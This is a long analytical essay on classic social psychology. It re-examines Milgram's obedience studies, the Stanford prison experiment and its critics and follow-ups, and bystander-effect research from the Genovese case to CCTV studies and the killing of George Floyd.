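Milgram's four prompts offer another way to test whether participants were obeying orders. The first is a request, the second appeals to the needs of the experiment, and only the fourth, which told participants they had no other choice, is plainly a command. If they were obeying orders, the fourth should have worked best, yet almost everyone who heard it refused to go on. One participant in Milgram's original sessions replied, "Yes I do have a choice." Among the actors, nine of the ten who heard the fourth prompt stopped at once. Reicher and Haslam think an order breaks the sense that the experimenter and the participant are working together, because it sets one against the other.

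A simpler explanation is that nobody heard the fourth prompt without having resisted three others, so the people who heard it were already close to quitting. Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by giving different people different prompts. Their participants had to attribute unpleasant qualities to groups of people, which is much less harmful than giving shocks. *Questioning authority* reports that the appeal to the needs of the experiment worked best and the order worked worst. This is good evidence that blunt orders put people off, but it is not clear that the same appeal would be as persuasive with a man screaming in the next room.

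Milgram's tapes give a different picture of which prompt mattered. *Please continue*, by the psychologist David Kaposi, reports on 140 recorded sessions. The experimenter said "Please continue" nearly three times as often as the other three prompts combined, and participants almost always did. He rarely tried to inspire or bully people, and when he argued with them, they tended to leave. This is again partly because the prompts went to different people. The mildest went to those who had only just begun to hesitate, and the experimenter would mostly have argued with people who were already arguing. But if the great majority of hesitations ended with a polite phrase that mentioned neither science nor duty, then neither stirring appeals to a cause nor stern commands can be the main reason participants went on.

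### What participants said straight afterwards

If engaged followership was right, people who had gone to 450 volts should have said afterwards that the research was worth it. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) analysed the 91 interviews that Milgram's team recorded straight after the sessions and found that few said this. Many denied that the learner was really being harmed and said they had trusted the experimenter not to let anything serious happen. Others said they had been following instructions.

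Haslam and Reicher replied in *A truth that does not always speak its name* (2018) that the interviews gave participants no reason to talk about science. The interviewer's questions amounted to an accusation of bad behaviour, so people defended themselves. They also argued that trusting the experimenter is a sign of identifying with him.

Their point about the questions is fair, since someone asked why he kept shocking a man who was begging to be let out will naturally say that he thought the man was all right. But if trusting the experimenter counts as followership, the theory becomes much harder to test, because it is hard to think of anything an obedient participant might have said that would not fit. Counting trust as followership also blurs the difference between believing that the learner is safe and believing that the science is worth his pain, and only the second belief makes a person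 a willing perpetrator. In their rejoinder (2018), Hollander and Turowetz maintained that participants had complied for several different reasons. Le and Caspar cite them for the conclusion that identification with the experimenter is too simple an explanation by itself.

After the study, Milgram sent participants a report and a questionnaire, and some praised the science in their comments. One wrote, "I am happy to have been of service." Reicher and Haslam found that people who expressed more commitment to the science in these comments were less distressed afterwards, but had been no less stressed during the session. They take this as evidence of engaged followership. However, the report had just told participants that obedience "may well be the crucial issue of our time" and that they had contributed to the first scientific work on it. This would appeal to anyone who felt bad about what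 he had done. The comments therefore show that belief in a good cause helped people live with having given the shocks, but they are poor evidence that it made them give the shocks.

### What the tapes recorded

In *From Legitimate to Illegitimate Violence*, Kaposi and David Sumeghy analysed 136 session tapes to see how well participants carried out the supposed memory test. The experimenter had told participants that it was very important to follow the procedure exactly, and the instructions lay on the desk throughout. Someone committed to the science should have followed them with some care, as should someone in an agentic state, who is supposed to be absorbed in doing what the authority wants. Yet obedient participants broke the procedure in nearly half of their shock sequences, compared with less than a third for those who later quit. According to Robbins in *Milgram's subjects were never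 aligned*, seven of the people who quit had made no mistakes up to then.

Timing might explain part of the gap. Petrova reports that both groups broke few rules at the start and many more once the learner began to protest, and people who quit early missed the worst of the protests. But the gap remains when the researchers compare only the sequences in which he was protesting. Obedient participants read the next question over his protests in 28.7 per cent of these sequences, compared with 9.4 per cent for those who quit. This made another shock almost certain, because the learner could hardly answer a question he couldn't hear.

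The experimenter rarely corrected any of this. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that his silence changed the session. The memory test stopped making sense, but he still expected the shocks to continue, so the stated rules no longer applied. Kaposi and Sumeghy compare this to coercive control, a term from domestic abuse research for domination that need not involve explicit threats. In *Milgram and Beyond*, Kaposi argues that the experimenter had power because he disengaged from participants' moral concerns.

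The rule-breaking counts against the idea that obedient participants were devoted to the research, but a person who badly wants an experiment to succeed may still make mistakes while someone is screaming. The experimenter's silence about these mistakes does not explain why some participants quit and others did not, because he was just as silent with those who quit, although they made fewer mistakes for him to ignore.

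Above all, the recordings give no direct evidence of motives, as Kaposi and Sumeghy acknowledge. A man who reads a question over a scream may be trying to drown it out, hurrying to finish, or panicking and forgetting the rules. He may also have decided that the screams are fake and see no reason to wait for them to end. It would help to run a version in which the experimenter corrected every mistake and made participants wait until the learner had finished protesting. If participants kept going because the procedure had fallen apart, more of them should then stop. If they kept going because they believed in the study, at least as many should continue.

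### How people tried to get out

In *The Repertoire of Resistance* (2015), Hollander identified six ways that participants resisted in 117 recorded sessions. Some were indirect, such as falling silent, swearing or sighing under their breath, and laughing. Participants also spoke to the learner, questioned the experimenter, and told him outright that they wanted to stop. Even people who went to 450 volts resisted, so they did not obey without a struggle. The clearest difference was that nearly everyone who quit had told the experimenter outright that they wanted to stop, while only a minority of those who finished had.

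This supports the idea that many participants were trapped, if being trapped means wanting to stop but failing to refuse. They could still leave, since the experimenter made no threats, the money was theirs whatever happened, and a firm refusal ended the session. Asking whether the learner was all right was natural, but it left the decision to the experimenter, who would say "Please continue".

One account probably doesn't fit everybody. Batta, the untroubled welder, is close to Milgram's picture of a man absorbed in doing his job. Braverman, the social worker, sounds like an engaged follower, though he appealed to science only after the session. Prozi fits both Milgram's claim about responsibility and the idea of a man who could not find his way out, but nothing he said suggests that he thought the shocks were a good thing. Judging by the tapes and interviews, there were many more participants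 like Prozi than true believers.

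## What does the Stanford prison experiment still show?

Milgram's participants had an experimenter in the room telling them to go on. Philip Zimbardo's study at Stanford University in August 1971 became famous because its guards seemed to turn cruel without anyone telling them to. If they did, a guard's role is enough to make an ordinary man cruel, even without orders or belief in a cause. Since 2018, researchers have had good reason to doubt that the guards acted without direction. The study is still a staple of psychology textbooks, and in October 2026 Netflix released a reality series based on it, as CNN reported in *A Netflix reality show evokes one of history's most controversial scientific experiments* (CP24, 2026).

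### The study as its designers reported it

Haney, Banks and Zimbardo, in *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (1973), set out to test the belief that prisons are brutal because of the kind of people who live and work in them. A newspaper advertisement offering men $15 a day to take part in a study of "prison life" drew 75 replies. The researchers chose the 24 who seemed most stable and mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour, and divided them at random into guards and prisoners. Three of the 24 were stand-ins who never took part, leaving eleven guards and ten prisoners.

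The Palo Alto police arrested the prisoners at home without warning and booked them at the station. The "prison" was a basement corridor in the psychology building. There each man was stripped and given a numbered smock to wear without underclothes, an ankle chain and a cap made from a nylon stocking. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses and carried batons. They worked eight-hour shifts in groups of three and then went home. Zimbardo acted as superintendent, and an undergraduate, David Jaffe, acted as warden. They told the guards to keep reasonable order and forbade them to hit anyone.

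On the second day the prisoners rebelled, and after the guards put the rebellion down, they harassed the prisoners more. Roll-calls that had taken ten minutes eventually lasted hours, and the guards began to treat sleeping, eating and going to the toilet as privileges. In 25 videotaped incidents, guards made 61 of the 67 insults and 27 of the 32 threats. Haney and his colleagues admitted that the cameras tended to record the most dramatic moments, so these counts show who dominated the clashes but not how common abuse was. The researchers released five prisoners early, four in acute distress and one with a rash they put down to stress. Zimbardo had planned to run the prison for up to two weeks but closed it after six days, the morning after Christina Maslach, a psychologist he was dating, confronted him about how the guards were treating the prisoners.

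Haney and colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it. They thought their study went a step beyond Milgram's, because no dominant authority stood over the guards. Zimbardo later wrote that the scripts attached to the two roles were the participants' "sole source of guidance".

The study's own results were already a problem for this conclusion. Some guards were tough but fair, a few hardly ever used their power, and others invented new humiliations. All eleven had the same role, so the role cannot explain why they behaved so differently. Because the men were randomly assigned, the study does show that being a guard rather than a prisoner changed how they behaved. But there was only one prison, so the study could not separate the effects of the uniforms, the briefing, the smocks, and the chief researcher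 acting as superintendent.

### What the archives held

The French researcher Thibault Le Texier worked through the study's records at Stanford and interviewed some of the participants. His *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) describes how students in one of Zimbardo's classes, including Jaffe, had run their own mock prison in Toyon Hall, a Stanford dormitory, three months before the experiment. Of the 17 rules that Zimbardo's prisoners had to memorize, 11 came from Toyon Hall, although the 1973 report had said that the guards and the warden drew up the rules.

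The guards also had more guidance than the published story suggested. At an orientation meeting the day before the prisoners arrived, Zimbardo told them they could make the prisoners feel bored, frustrated, afraid and powerless. Once the study had begun, Jaffe took aside a guard named John Mark, who was hanging back, and told him that "every guard is going to be what we call a tough guard". In the archive's recording of their conversation, Mark repeatedly resists and Jaffe keeps pressing him to get more involved.

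Le Texier also stressed that nobody had told the guards they were subjects of the experiment. The 1973 report mentioned in passing that the guards generally believed the researchers were interested in the prisoners, but according to In-Mind's *Doing ill for 'the greater good'*, later accounts left this out. A guard who believed he was a research assistant may have seen harassing prisoners as his job. He would also have had a reason to keep the researchers happy, because participants were to be paid only at the end.

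This evidence shows that the guards had guidance beyond the two roles and that the authority Zimbardo claimed to have removed was still there, although it does not show that he ordered anyone to be cruel.

### Zimbardo's reply

Zimbardo (2018) answered six criticisms in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*. He acknowledged the conversation with Mark and printed part of it, but argued that asking someone to be firm is mild compared with the pressure that real prisons put on their staff. He said that none of the guards was domineering in the first two shifts, despite what Jaffe had asked for, and that several became much tougher only after the prisoners rebelled. He also argued that if the instructions had caused the cruelty, the milder guards would have been cruel too.

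Zimbardo's point about timing is good, because an instruction that had no effect until a rebellion broke out cannot be the whole cause of the cruelty. His argument about the milder guards helps him less. If their behavior shows that the instructions did not produce cruelty, it also shows that the role did not. He went on to say that the cruel guards "chose to act on their own initiative", which is close to what his critics believe.

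The harshest guard was David Eshelman, whom the prisoners called "John Wayne". He said afterwards that he had modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke*. Zimbardo replied that Eshelman's behaviour went far beyond acting tough. On the fifth night, Eshelman made prisoners simulate sodomy while he and the two other guards on his shift shouted abuse and laughed. Zimbardo is right that playing a part does not make this harmless, because the prisoners were really humiliated. But behaviour copied from a film is weak evidence that a uniform alone brings out cruelty.

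Doug Korpi, the first prisoner to leave, told the journalist Ben Blum that he had faked his breakdown. Zimbardo replied that a researcher has to treat an apparent breakdown as real, and that Korpi had earlier called the study the most upsetting experience of his life. Korpi has told the story in several ways, so it is safest not to rely on his account. More importantly, Zimbardo said in the same reply that prisoners could get out only if the parole board released them or if they became, or acted, seriously disturbed. In 1973 he and his colleagues had emphasized that some prisoners offered to give up their pay in return for parole, then went quietly back to their cells to wait for a decision. They took this as proof of how real the prison had become, because the men could simply have quit. If there were only two ways out, these prisoners may have understood their position correctly.

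Zimbardo conceded what he called the study's major flaw, that no independent observer had watched events while he was acting as superintendent. He did not mention Toyon Hall or explain why the guards thought they were not being studied. He said the guards could have earned their pay by playing cards for most of a shift, which is hard to believe because the warden had a talk with the one guard who tried something like it. He also restated the main conclusion more modestly, as a warning about what *might* happen to people who underestimate social roles and outside pressure.

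### Did the volunteers guess, or bring it with them?

The first serious challenge came in 1975, when Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi asked whether the participants had simply done what they thought Zimbardo wanted. They sent a description of the procedure to college students who did not know the study and asked them what the researchers expected to find. About four in five guessed the hypothesis, and about nine in ten predicted that the guards would be hostile and oppressive. The cues were therefore easy to read, but this doesn't show that the guards acted on them. Zimbardo's own theory also says that people already have a picture of how guards behave, so he too would expect students to predict hostility. The result fits both views, but it leaves less of the guards' behavior to attribute to the prison itself.

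An advertisement for a study of prison life may also attract unusual people. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, placed two nearly identical advertisements, one for a psychological study "of prison life" and one that left those words out. The men who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). According to The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland suggested that such people, once together, may have "mutually weakened each other's constraints against abuse".

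The self-selection study casts real doubt on the claim that the Stanford guards were ordinary. Haney and colleagues found that their sample scored in the normal range on a general personality test, but that test did not measure aggressiveness or narcissism. Still, self-selection cannot explain why the guards were cruel and the prisoners were not, because the volunteers were assigned to those roles at random. Nobody knows whether an advertisement about prisons attracted the same sort of student in 1971 as it did more than thirty years later, when many would have heard of Zimbardo's experiment. Real prison officers also choose their work, so a self-selected sample may be a better model of a prison than a representative one.

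### Three regimes in one basement

The best-designed of the follow-up studies took place at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams (1979), in *The Effects of Three Experimental Prison Environments on the Behavior of Non-Convict Volunteer Subjects*, recruited 60 men with full-time jobs, among them teachers, labourers and a barman, and checked that they were psychologically stable. They randomly divided the men into six groups, each with six prisoners and four officers. Each group spent four days in a mock prison in the same basement, following the same daily routine. Two groups lived under each of three regimes, which differed in the officers' training and in a few details, such as how the officers addressed the prisoners.

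| | Standard Custodial | Individualized Custodial | Participatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officers learned to do | Keep prisoners secure and call them by number | Keep them secure but respect them and use their names | Get to know them and involve them in decisions |
| Control rated as authoritarian | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Average hostility of exchanges, from 1 to 11 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Incident reports by officers | 28 | 2 | 2 |
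| Average time spent on a search | 45 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |

The raters worked from transcripts with identifying details removed, which limited how much their expectations could influence the ratings. They agreed well about hostility but only modestly about the type of control.

The Standard Custodial officers had learned to keep prisoners from escaping, not to be unpleasant to them, and the prison rules banned harassment. Hostility still developed on both sides. Some prisoners spent most of their time working out ways to belittle the officers. One tried to escape through a manhole in the lavatory, and a piece of concrete narrowly missed the officer waiting outside. When prisoners stole a matchbook, the officers searched for hours until they had found every match.

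Lovibond and his colleagues tried to hide what they were studying. Their consent form warned that some psychologists believed such experiments could cause permanent harm, which led most of the men to think the study was about stress. But the officers could still tell what their trainers wanted, and they did, in the researchers' words, "precisely what was asked of them". The most striking incident is also ambiguous. On the last night of one run, two disgruntled officers seemed likely to quit. The superintendent gave them beer, told them everything and asked them to go through the motions the next day. In the morning, one of them stood to attention and called him "Sir" when the two were alone. He may have slipped back into the role, or he may have been keeping to the agreement more thoroughly than he needed to.

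The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the men in a group affected each other, which leaves only two independent results for each regime. The two Standard Custodial groups were the most hostile of the six. There are 15 ways to choose two groups out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 15 if the regimes made no difference. The size of the gaps makes chance less likely than that, but one more pair of groups would have made the evidence much stronger.

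Lovibond and colleagues took their results as support for Zimbardo, and he has cited them as a replication. The results do support him on one point. Similar men assigned at random to different regimes treated each other very differently, which character alone can't explain. But the officers had the same role in all three regimes, while the people in charge defined the job differently in each. If the role by itself made men cruel, the Participatory officers should have been cruel too, but some men in their groups came to call the prison their "commune".

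### The BBC prison

Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, describe a study in which they randomly divided men into guards and prisoners for eight days while the BBC filmed them. Unlike Zimbardo, they did not tell the guards how to behave. The guards did not identify with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overcame them. The men then set up a more equal system. When it began to fail, some proposed a harsh new regime, and the others grew less willing to resist it. Reicher and Haslam concluded that people come to accept tyranny when their groups fail and leave them powerless.

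Times Higher Education's *Re-engaging with the Stanford Prison Experiment* reports that in 2006 Zimbardo dismissed the BBC Prison Study as a "scientifically irresponsible 'made-for-TV study'". In his 2018 reply he pointed out that the participants wore microphones and knew their families and colleagues would be watching, and that researchers intervened throughout. This is a strong objection to using the study as evidence that guards are naturally gentle, because few people will bully a stranger on national television. It is a weaker objection to the claim that guards need something more than the role to become abusive, since the role is not very powerful if being filmed is enough to cancel its effect.

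Zimbardo tried to discredit the BBC study by quoting an email from Philip Bimpson, who led the prisoners' revolt. Bimpson complained that the BBC was exploiting the group, but he also said that the prisoners had won because they organised themselves faster, while the guards failed to agree on a set of rules. That is close to Reicher and Haslam's explanation. Like the Stanford study, though, theirs followed a single group of men, and different volunteers might have produced a stronger team of guards.

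In August 2018 the two sides issued a joint statement calling for an open and respectful debate, according to The Psychologist's *Debate about ideas, not about personalities* (2018). They still disagreed about what had happened at Stanford.

### The experimenters as leaders

In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (2019), Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel used the archives to extend to Stanford the idea of engaged followership, which Haslam and Reicher had applied to Milgram. They argue that a role is unlikely to make people cruel unless leaders persuade them that they belong to a group with a noble cause that requires harsh acts. They call this kind of persuasion identity leadership. In the conversation with John Mark, Jaffe spoke throughout of what "we" needed. He told Mark, "We're not doing this because we're sadists", and said that the study needed toughness to work and might lead to serious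 prison reform.

The recording is good evidence that the experimenters tried to lead the guards in this way, but much weaker evidence that they succeeded, because the one guard it captures kept resisting. In a Twitter poll reported by In-Mind, only 4 per cent of respondents thought the conversation fitted the claim that guards conformed "naturally" to their role. The poll shows what listeners thought of Jaffe, but not what the other guards believed. Nobody measured in 1971 how far each guard identified with Zimbardo's team, so we can't check whether those who did were the harshest. The closest example is Eshelman, who told Stanford's alumni magazine in 2011 that he had set out to force some action so that the researchers would have something to work with. But he said this forty years later, when it was also the more flattering explanation.

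Some of Haney and colleagues' findings fit this account poorly. Guards often harassed prisoners more when they were alone with them and out of range of the recording equipment. One guard tried to keep a prisoner in solitary confinement all night and hide it from the experimenters, whom the guards considered too soft. People who are cruel to please their leaders do not usually hide it from them. These guards seem more likely to have been loyal to one another or to have begun to enjoy themselves; one wrote afterwards that "Power can be a great pleasure."

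The strong situational claim, that the role of guard by itself makes normal men cruel, is false. Many of the Stanford guards were not cruel, and Sydney's Participatory officers and the BBC's guards mostly got along with their prisoners or gave way to them. But leadership is also part of a person's situation, and the University of Exeter quotes Alexander Haslam as saying that it would be "foolish to argue that situation has no effect". A weaker claim still holds: the way an institution defines a job can make ordinary people treat others badly even when nobody has asked them to be cruel. The best evidence for this comes from Sydney, where training that stressed security was enough to sour relations within four days. Stanford also shows that treatment can become much worse when those in charge push for toughness and nobody outside is watching. But it was a single prison with many influences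 acting at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The archives do little to change Zimbardo's report that none of the "good guards" ever stepped in to stop the others. One guard said that when his colleagues' behaviour bothered him, he usually walked out and took another duty. Jaffe had asked the guards to be tough, and a guard might have feared trouble if he objected, but there is no sign that anyone ordered the milder guards to keep quiet. When asked afterwards why they had gone on harassing men who were plainly breaking down, most guards said they were only playing a role, though none of them had doubted that the distress was real.

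## Do people fail to help when others are present?

Failing to help can be a form of ordinary wrongdoing. The milder guards at Stanford did little harm themselves, but they did not stop the guards who mistreated the prisoners. Psychologists began studying why people fail to help because of a murder in New York, but the account they relied on was mistaken.

### The Genovese case

Early on 13 March 1964, Winston Moseley attacked Kitty Genovese near her home in Queens and killed her. New York had 636 murders that year, and the New York Times gave this one four paragraphs, according to Bend Bulletin's obituary of Moseley, *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016). Two weeks later, the Times reported on its front page that 38 people had watched Moseley attack her three times over more than half an hour, and that nobody called the police until she was dead. Commentators blamed the witnesses'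 inaction on moral decay and big-city life.

Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, checked this story against the trial transcripts and other legal documents. Three trial witnesses had seen Moseley and Genovese together, but none reported seeing a stabbing. One woman saw the two standing close together, thought nothing of it and went back to bed. Another witness, Robert Mozer, shouted, and Moseley ran off. Genovese got up and staggered round the corner of the building, out of these witnesses' sight. Moseley came back and attacked her again in a stairwell, where only one known witness, Carl Ross, could have seen him. Ross telephoned a neighbour, Sophie Farrar, who called the police and ran to Genovese. She was still alive when the police arrived. Several residents have said that someone also called the police after the first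 attack, but most of these claims surfaced decades later.

The corrected story does not clear every witness of blame. Charles Skoller, an assistant district attorney at the time, said his office found only about half a dozen people who had seen anything prosecutors could use. But he thought more than 38 might have heard the screams, and he said prosecutors kept two witnesses off the stand because the witnesses' "horrible conduct" might distract the jury.

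Manning and colleagues found the story of the inactive neighbours in all ten of the popular textbooks they examined. They think its influence on the field made psychologists slow to ask how a group might encourage people to help. But the laboratory findings that followed don't depend on the story, because the researchers knew exactly who had heard what.

### The seizure study

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, accepted the Times's account but doubted that the neighbours were callous. Each neighbour could see lights in other windows and might have felt less obliged to act because others could act instead. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. They predicted that a person is less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists now call the bystander effect.

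The participants were 72 students at New York University, 59 of them women. Each sat alone in a small room and joined an intercom discussion about the problems of college life. The experimenter said he would not be listening. All the other voices were recordings. One of them, a young man, mentioned with embarrassment that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, made choking sounds and said he was going to die, and after about two minutes his voice cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not talk to the others or find out what they were doing. The researchers timed how long each participant took to leave the room and report the emergency.

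| Others who could supposedly hear the seizure | Reported it before the voice cut out | Average time to respond | Chance that at least one bystander would have reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column applies a formula from Darley and Latané's paper. If each of n bystanders independently helps with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With five bystanders, each with a 0.31 probability of helping, this is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent. By the time the victim's voice cut out, his chance of getting help was about the same however many people were listening. But he would have waited longer if more people were listening. After 45 seconds, about half of the lone bystanders had gone for help, and nobody in the largest groups had.

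The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweating palms and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected what they did. The table contradicts them, so people's own accounts of why they failed to help are weak evidence.

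A third of the students later ticked a box saying it had crossed their minds that the seizure might be fake. Like Milgram's participants, they were answering after the event, and these students had already learned that the seizure was fake. The microphone recordings made during the seizure are better evidence. Several students said to themselves something like "My God, he's having a fit."

Darley and Latané also looked for a type of person who does not help. Of 16 measures of personality and background, only the size of the place where a student grew up was related to how fast she responded (r = −.26), and chance alone would produce about one significant result in sixteen. They concluded that personality might matter less than people assume, but the study was too small to support this. With about 65 people, a correlation has to reach roughly .24 to be statistically significant, so the study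 would probably have missed a trait whose effect was of average size for social psychology.

### Five steps and three mechanisms

People in the seizure study could not see each other, but in most emergencies they can. Latané and Darley tested that situation in a second experiment the same year, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Male students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a wall vent. Of those who were alone, 75 per cent left to report it. When the student sat with two confederates who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, 10 per cent reported it. The others stayed, coughing and waving the smoke away from their papers.

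In the remaining version, all three people were real participants. If each had behaved as he would have alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did in only 38 per cent. Since 75 per cent of people reported it when alone, the presence of others here did make it less likely that anyone would report the smoke.

Latané and Darley described helping as the last of five steps. A bystander has to notice that something is happening, interpret it as an emergency, take responsibility, know how to help, and then do it. A bystander who fails at any step doesn't help the victim. The neighbour who saw two people standing together and went back to bed failed at the second step, and the number of other neighbours had nothing to do with it. Researchers still use the model, for example in work on sexual violence, which *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables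 Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* (Mainwaring, Gabbert and Scott, 2022) summarises.

Other people can interfere with helping at different steps, through three mechanisms that are easy to confuse. Diffusion of responsibility affects the third step, when a person knows there is an emergency but feels that someone else could deal with it. The person only has to believe that others are present, which is why the effect could occur over the intercom.

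The second mechanism affects how people interpret what is happening. Someone who is unsure whether smoke means fire looks at the others, who seem calm. But they may seem calm only because they are also unsure and are watching him. Each person takes the others' hesitation as evidence that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The smoke study fits this explanation well, since the students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam, air-conditioning vapour or even a "truth gas", and none said he had thought it was a fire. Diffusion of responsibility is a less natural explanation here because the students were in danger themselves, and people who think a building is on fire do not usually leave their own escape to someone else.

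The third mechanism is fear of embarrassment. A person may be fairly sure that help is needed and willing to give it, but hold back because he would look foolish in front of others if he were wrong. Latané and Darley later tried to separate the three mechanisms with closed-circuit television, which let them control whether a participant could see the other bystander and whether the other bystander could see him. Helping fell further as they added each mechanism, so all three seem to be real. In an ordinary crowd the mechanisms act together, and an observer can't tell which of them is keeping a bystander from helping.

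### The volunteer's dilemma

Diffusion of responsibility can arise even among people who all want the victim to be safe. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed how in 1985 with a game he called the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n people witness an emergency. They all care about the victim, so each gains a benefit b if anyone helps. Whoever helps also loses c, which is smaller than b. They all decide at once, without knowing what the others will do. A lone bystander helps because b − c is greater than zero. When there are several, each would rather someone else helped.

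Let q be the probability that any one person does not help. A person who helps gets b − c for certain. A person who does not help gets b unless all the other n − 1 people also hold back, so on average he gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). If one of these were larger, everybody would choose it, so the game settles where they are equal:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody helps if all n people hold back, and the probability of that is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

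Suppose the cost of helping is a fifth of the benefit, so c/b = 0.2. With two bystanders, each helps 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody helps is 0.2², or 4 per cent. With five, each helps only 33 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody helps rises to 0.2^1.25, or about 13 per cent. In very large groups, that chance approaches 20 per cent.

The predicted rates for individuals (100, 80 and 33 per cent for one, two and five bystanders) are not far from the 85, 62 and 31 per cent in the seizure study, although 0.2 is an arbitrary choice and another value would fit less well. The theory's prediction that a victim is less likely to get help from a larger group is less accurate. In the seizure study, the victim's chances of getting help by the end barely depended on the number of listeners. In a 2017 study, the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had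 people play the game for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer, which is the opposite of what it predicts. People seem to volunteer somewhat more than the theory predicts, and in a large group a few such people are enough to make help likely.

The game has another solution, in which everyone knows who is supposed to help and that person does. Strangers in a crowd usually have no way to agree on who that is, but a victim can decide for them by pointing at one person and asking him to call an ambulance.

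### How large is the effect?

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, or an r of about .17. In Funder and Ozer's illustration of an effect this size, about 59 of 100 lone bystanders would help, compared with 41 of 100 who were with others. That difference is real but much smaller than the gap between 85 and 31 per cent in the seizure study. The averaging method assumed that all the studies measured one underlying effect, but the paper's own results show that the effect varied with the kind of emergency.

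The bystander effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous, when the perpetrator was present, and when helping was physically risky. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly, which would reduce pluralistic ignorance. Other bystanders may also be welcome as physical support. The effect was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were real participants rather than passive confederates. Experiments with passive confederates therefore show how people respond when everyone else has already decided to do nothing, which is not usually the case in a crowd.

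An earlier experiment by Fischer, which The Psychologist describes, shows the effect of danger more directly. Participants watched a man become aggressive towards a woman, either alone or with a confederate who shrugged and said he didn't want to get involved. When the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of those alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those with the confederate. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

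Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, goes further and says that more bystanders make help more likely in violent emergencies. This may well be true of the victim's chance of getting help from anyone. For an individual bystander's willingness to help, Fischer's experiment and the average across studies indicate that danger shrinks the bystander effect, sometimes to almost nothing.

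### Fights on camera

Laboratory studies cannot ethically stage real violence, but city cameras record it. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England, ranging from heated arguments to serious assaults. Coders counted as intervention any act that might calm the conflict or help the victim, such as making a pacifying gesture, stepping between two people, pulling an attacker away or consoling the victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts. This rate did not differ significantly between the three countries, although people feel much less safe in Cape Town.

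This finding is compatible with the bystander effect. The bystander effect concerns how likely each person is to help, while the camera study measured whether anyone did. Suppose each person in a crowd of ten independently has a 0.3 probability of helping. On average, seven of them will do nothing, but the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. A lone bystander would have to be almost certain to help to give the victim the same chance.

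In the footage, an average of 16.3 bystanders were present at each conflict and 3.8 of them intervened, so roughly three in four did not. But each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1, so ten extra would multiply them by about 2.6. If bystanders had acted independently and about one in four had helped, somebody in a crowd of 16 would have intervened about 98 per cent of the time. The real figure was lower, partly because some crowds were small, and perhaps also because people who can see each other sometimes all do nothing, as they did in the smoke experiment.

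The 90.9 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The study counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including their friends, and Levine's review cites other camera research in which people's social ties predicted whether they stepped in. The cameras also covered entertainment and business districts, which are usually busy, so a stranger attacked while walking home alone may be less likely to get help. Calming gestures counted as interventions whether or not they worked. Earlier studies found lower rates, from 10.8 per cent of incidents in one set of police files to 73.8 per cent in another. But police files are unlikely to mention someone who put a hand on an angry man's arm, so the camera figure is probably closer to the truth.

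Levine reports that people who step in have a low risk of injury, and that their success depends on how many step in and how well they coordinate. Most bystander training aims to persuade people to act, which may be the wrong emphasis where somebody usually does. For sexual violence, Mainwaring and colleagues reviewed 85 studies and found it unclear whether the presence of other bystanders made people more or less likely to intervene. People were consistently more willing to intervene when they believed their peers would support them. Most of these studies measured people's intentions rather than their behavior.

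### The killing of George Floyd

On 25 May 2020, the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes while Floyd lay handcuffed in the street, and Floyd died. In *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* (2025), Levine, Walton and colleagues used 12 videos from officers' cameras, street cameras and phones to transcribe what bystanders said and did. They counted 205 spoken attempts to intervene in under twelve minutes, 177 of them addressed to the police. The speakers did not know Floyd or one another.

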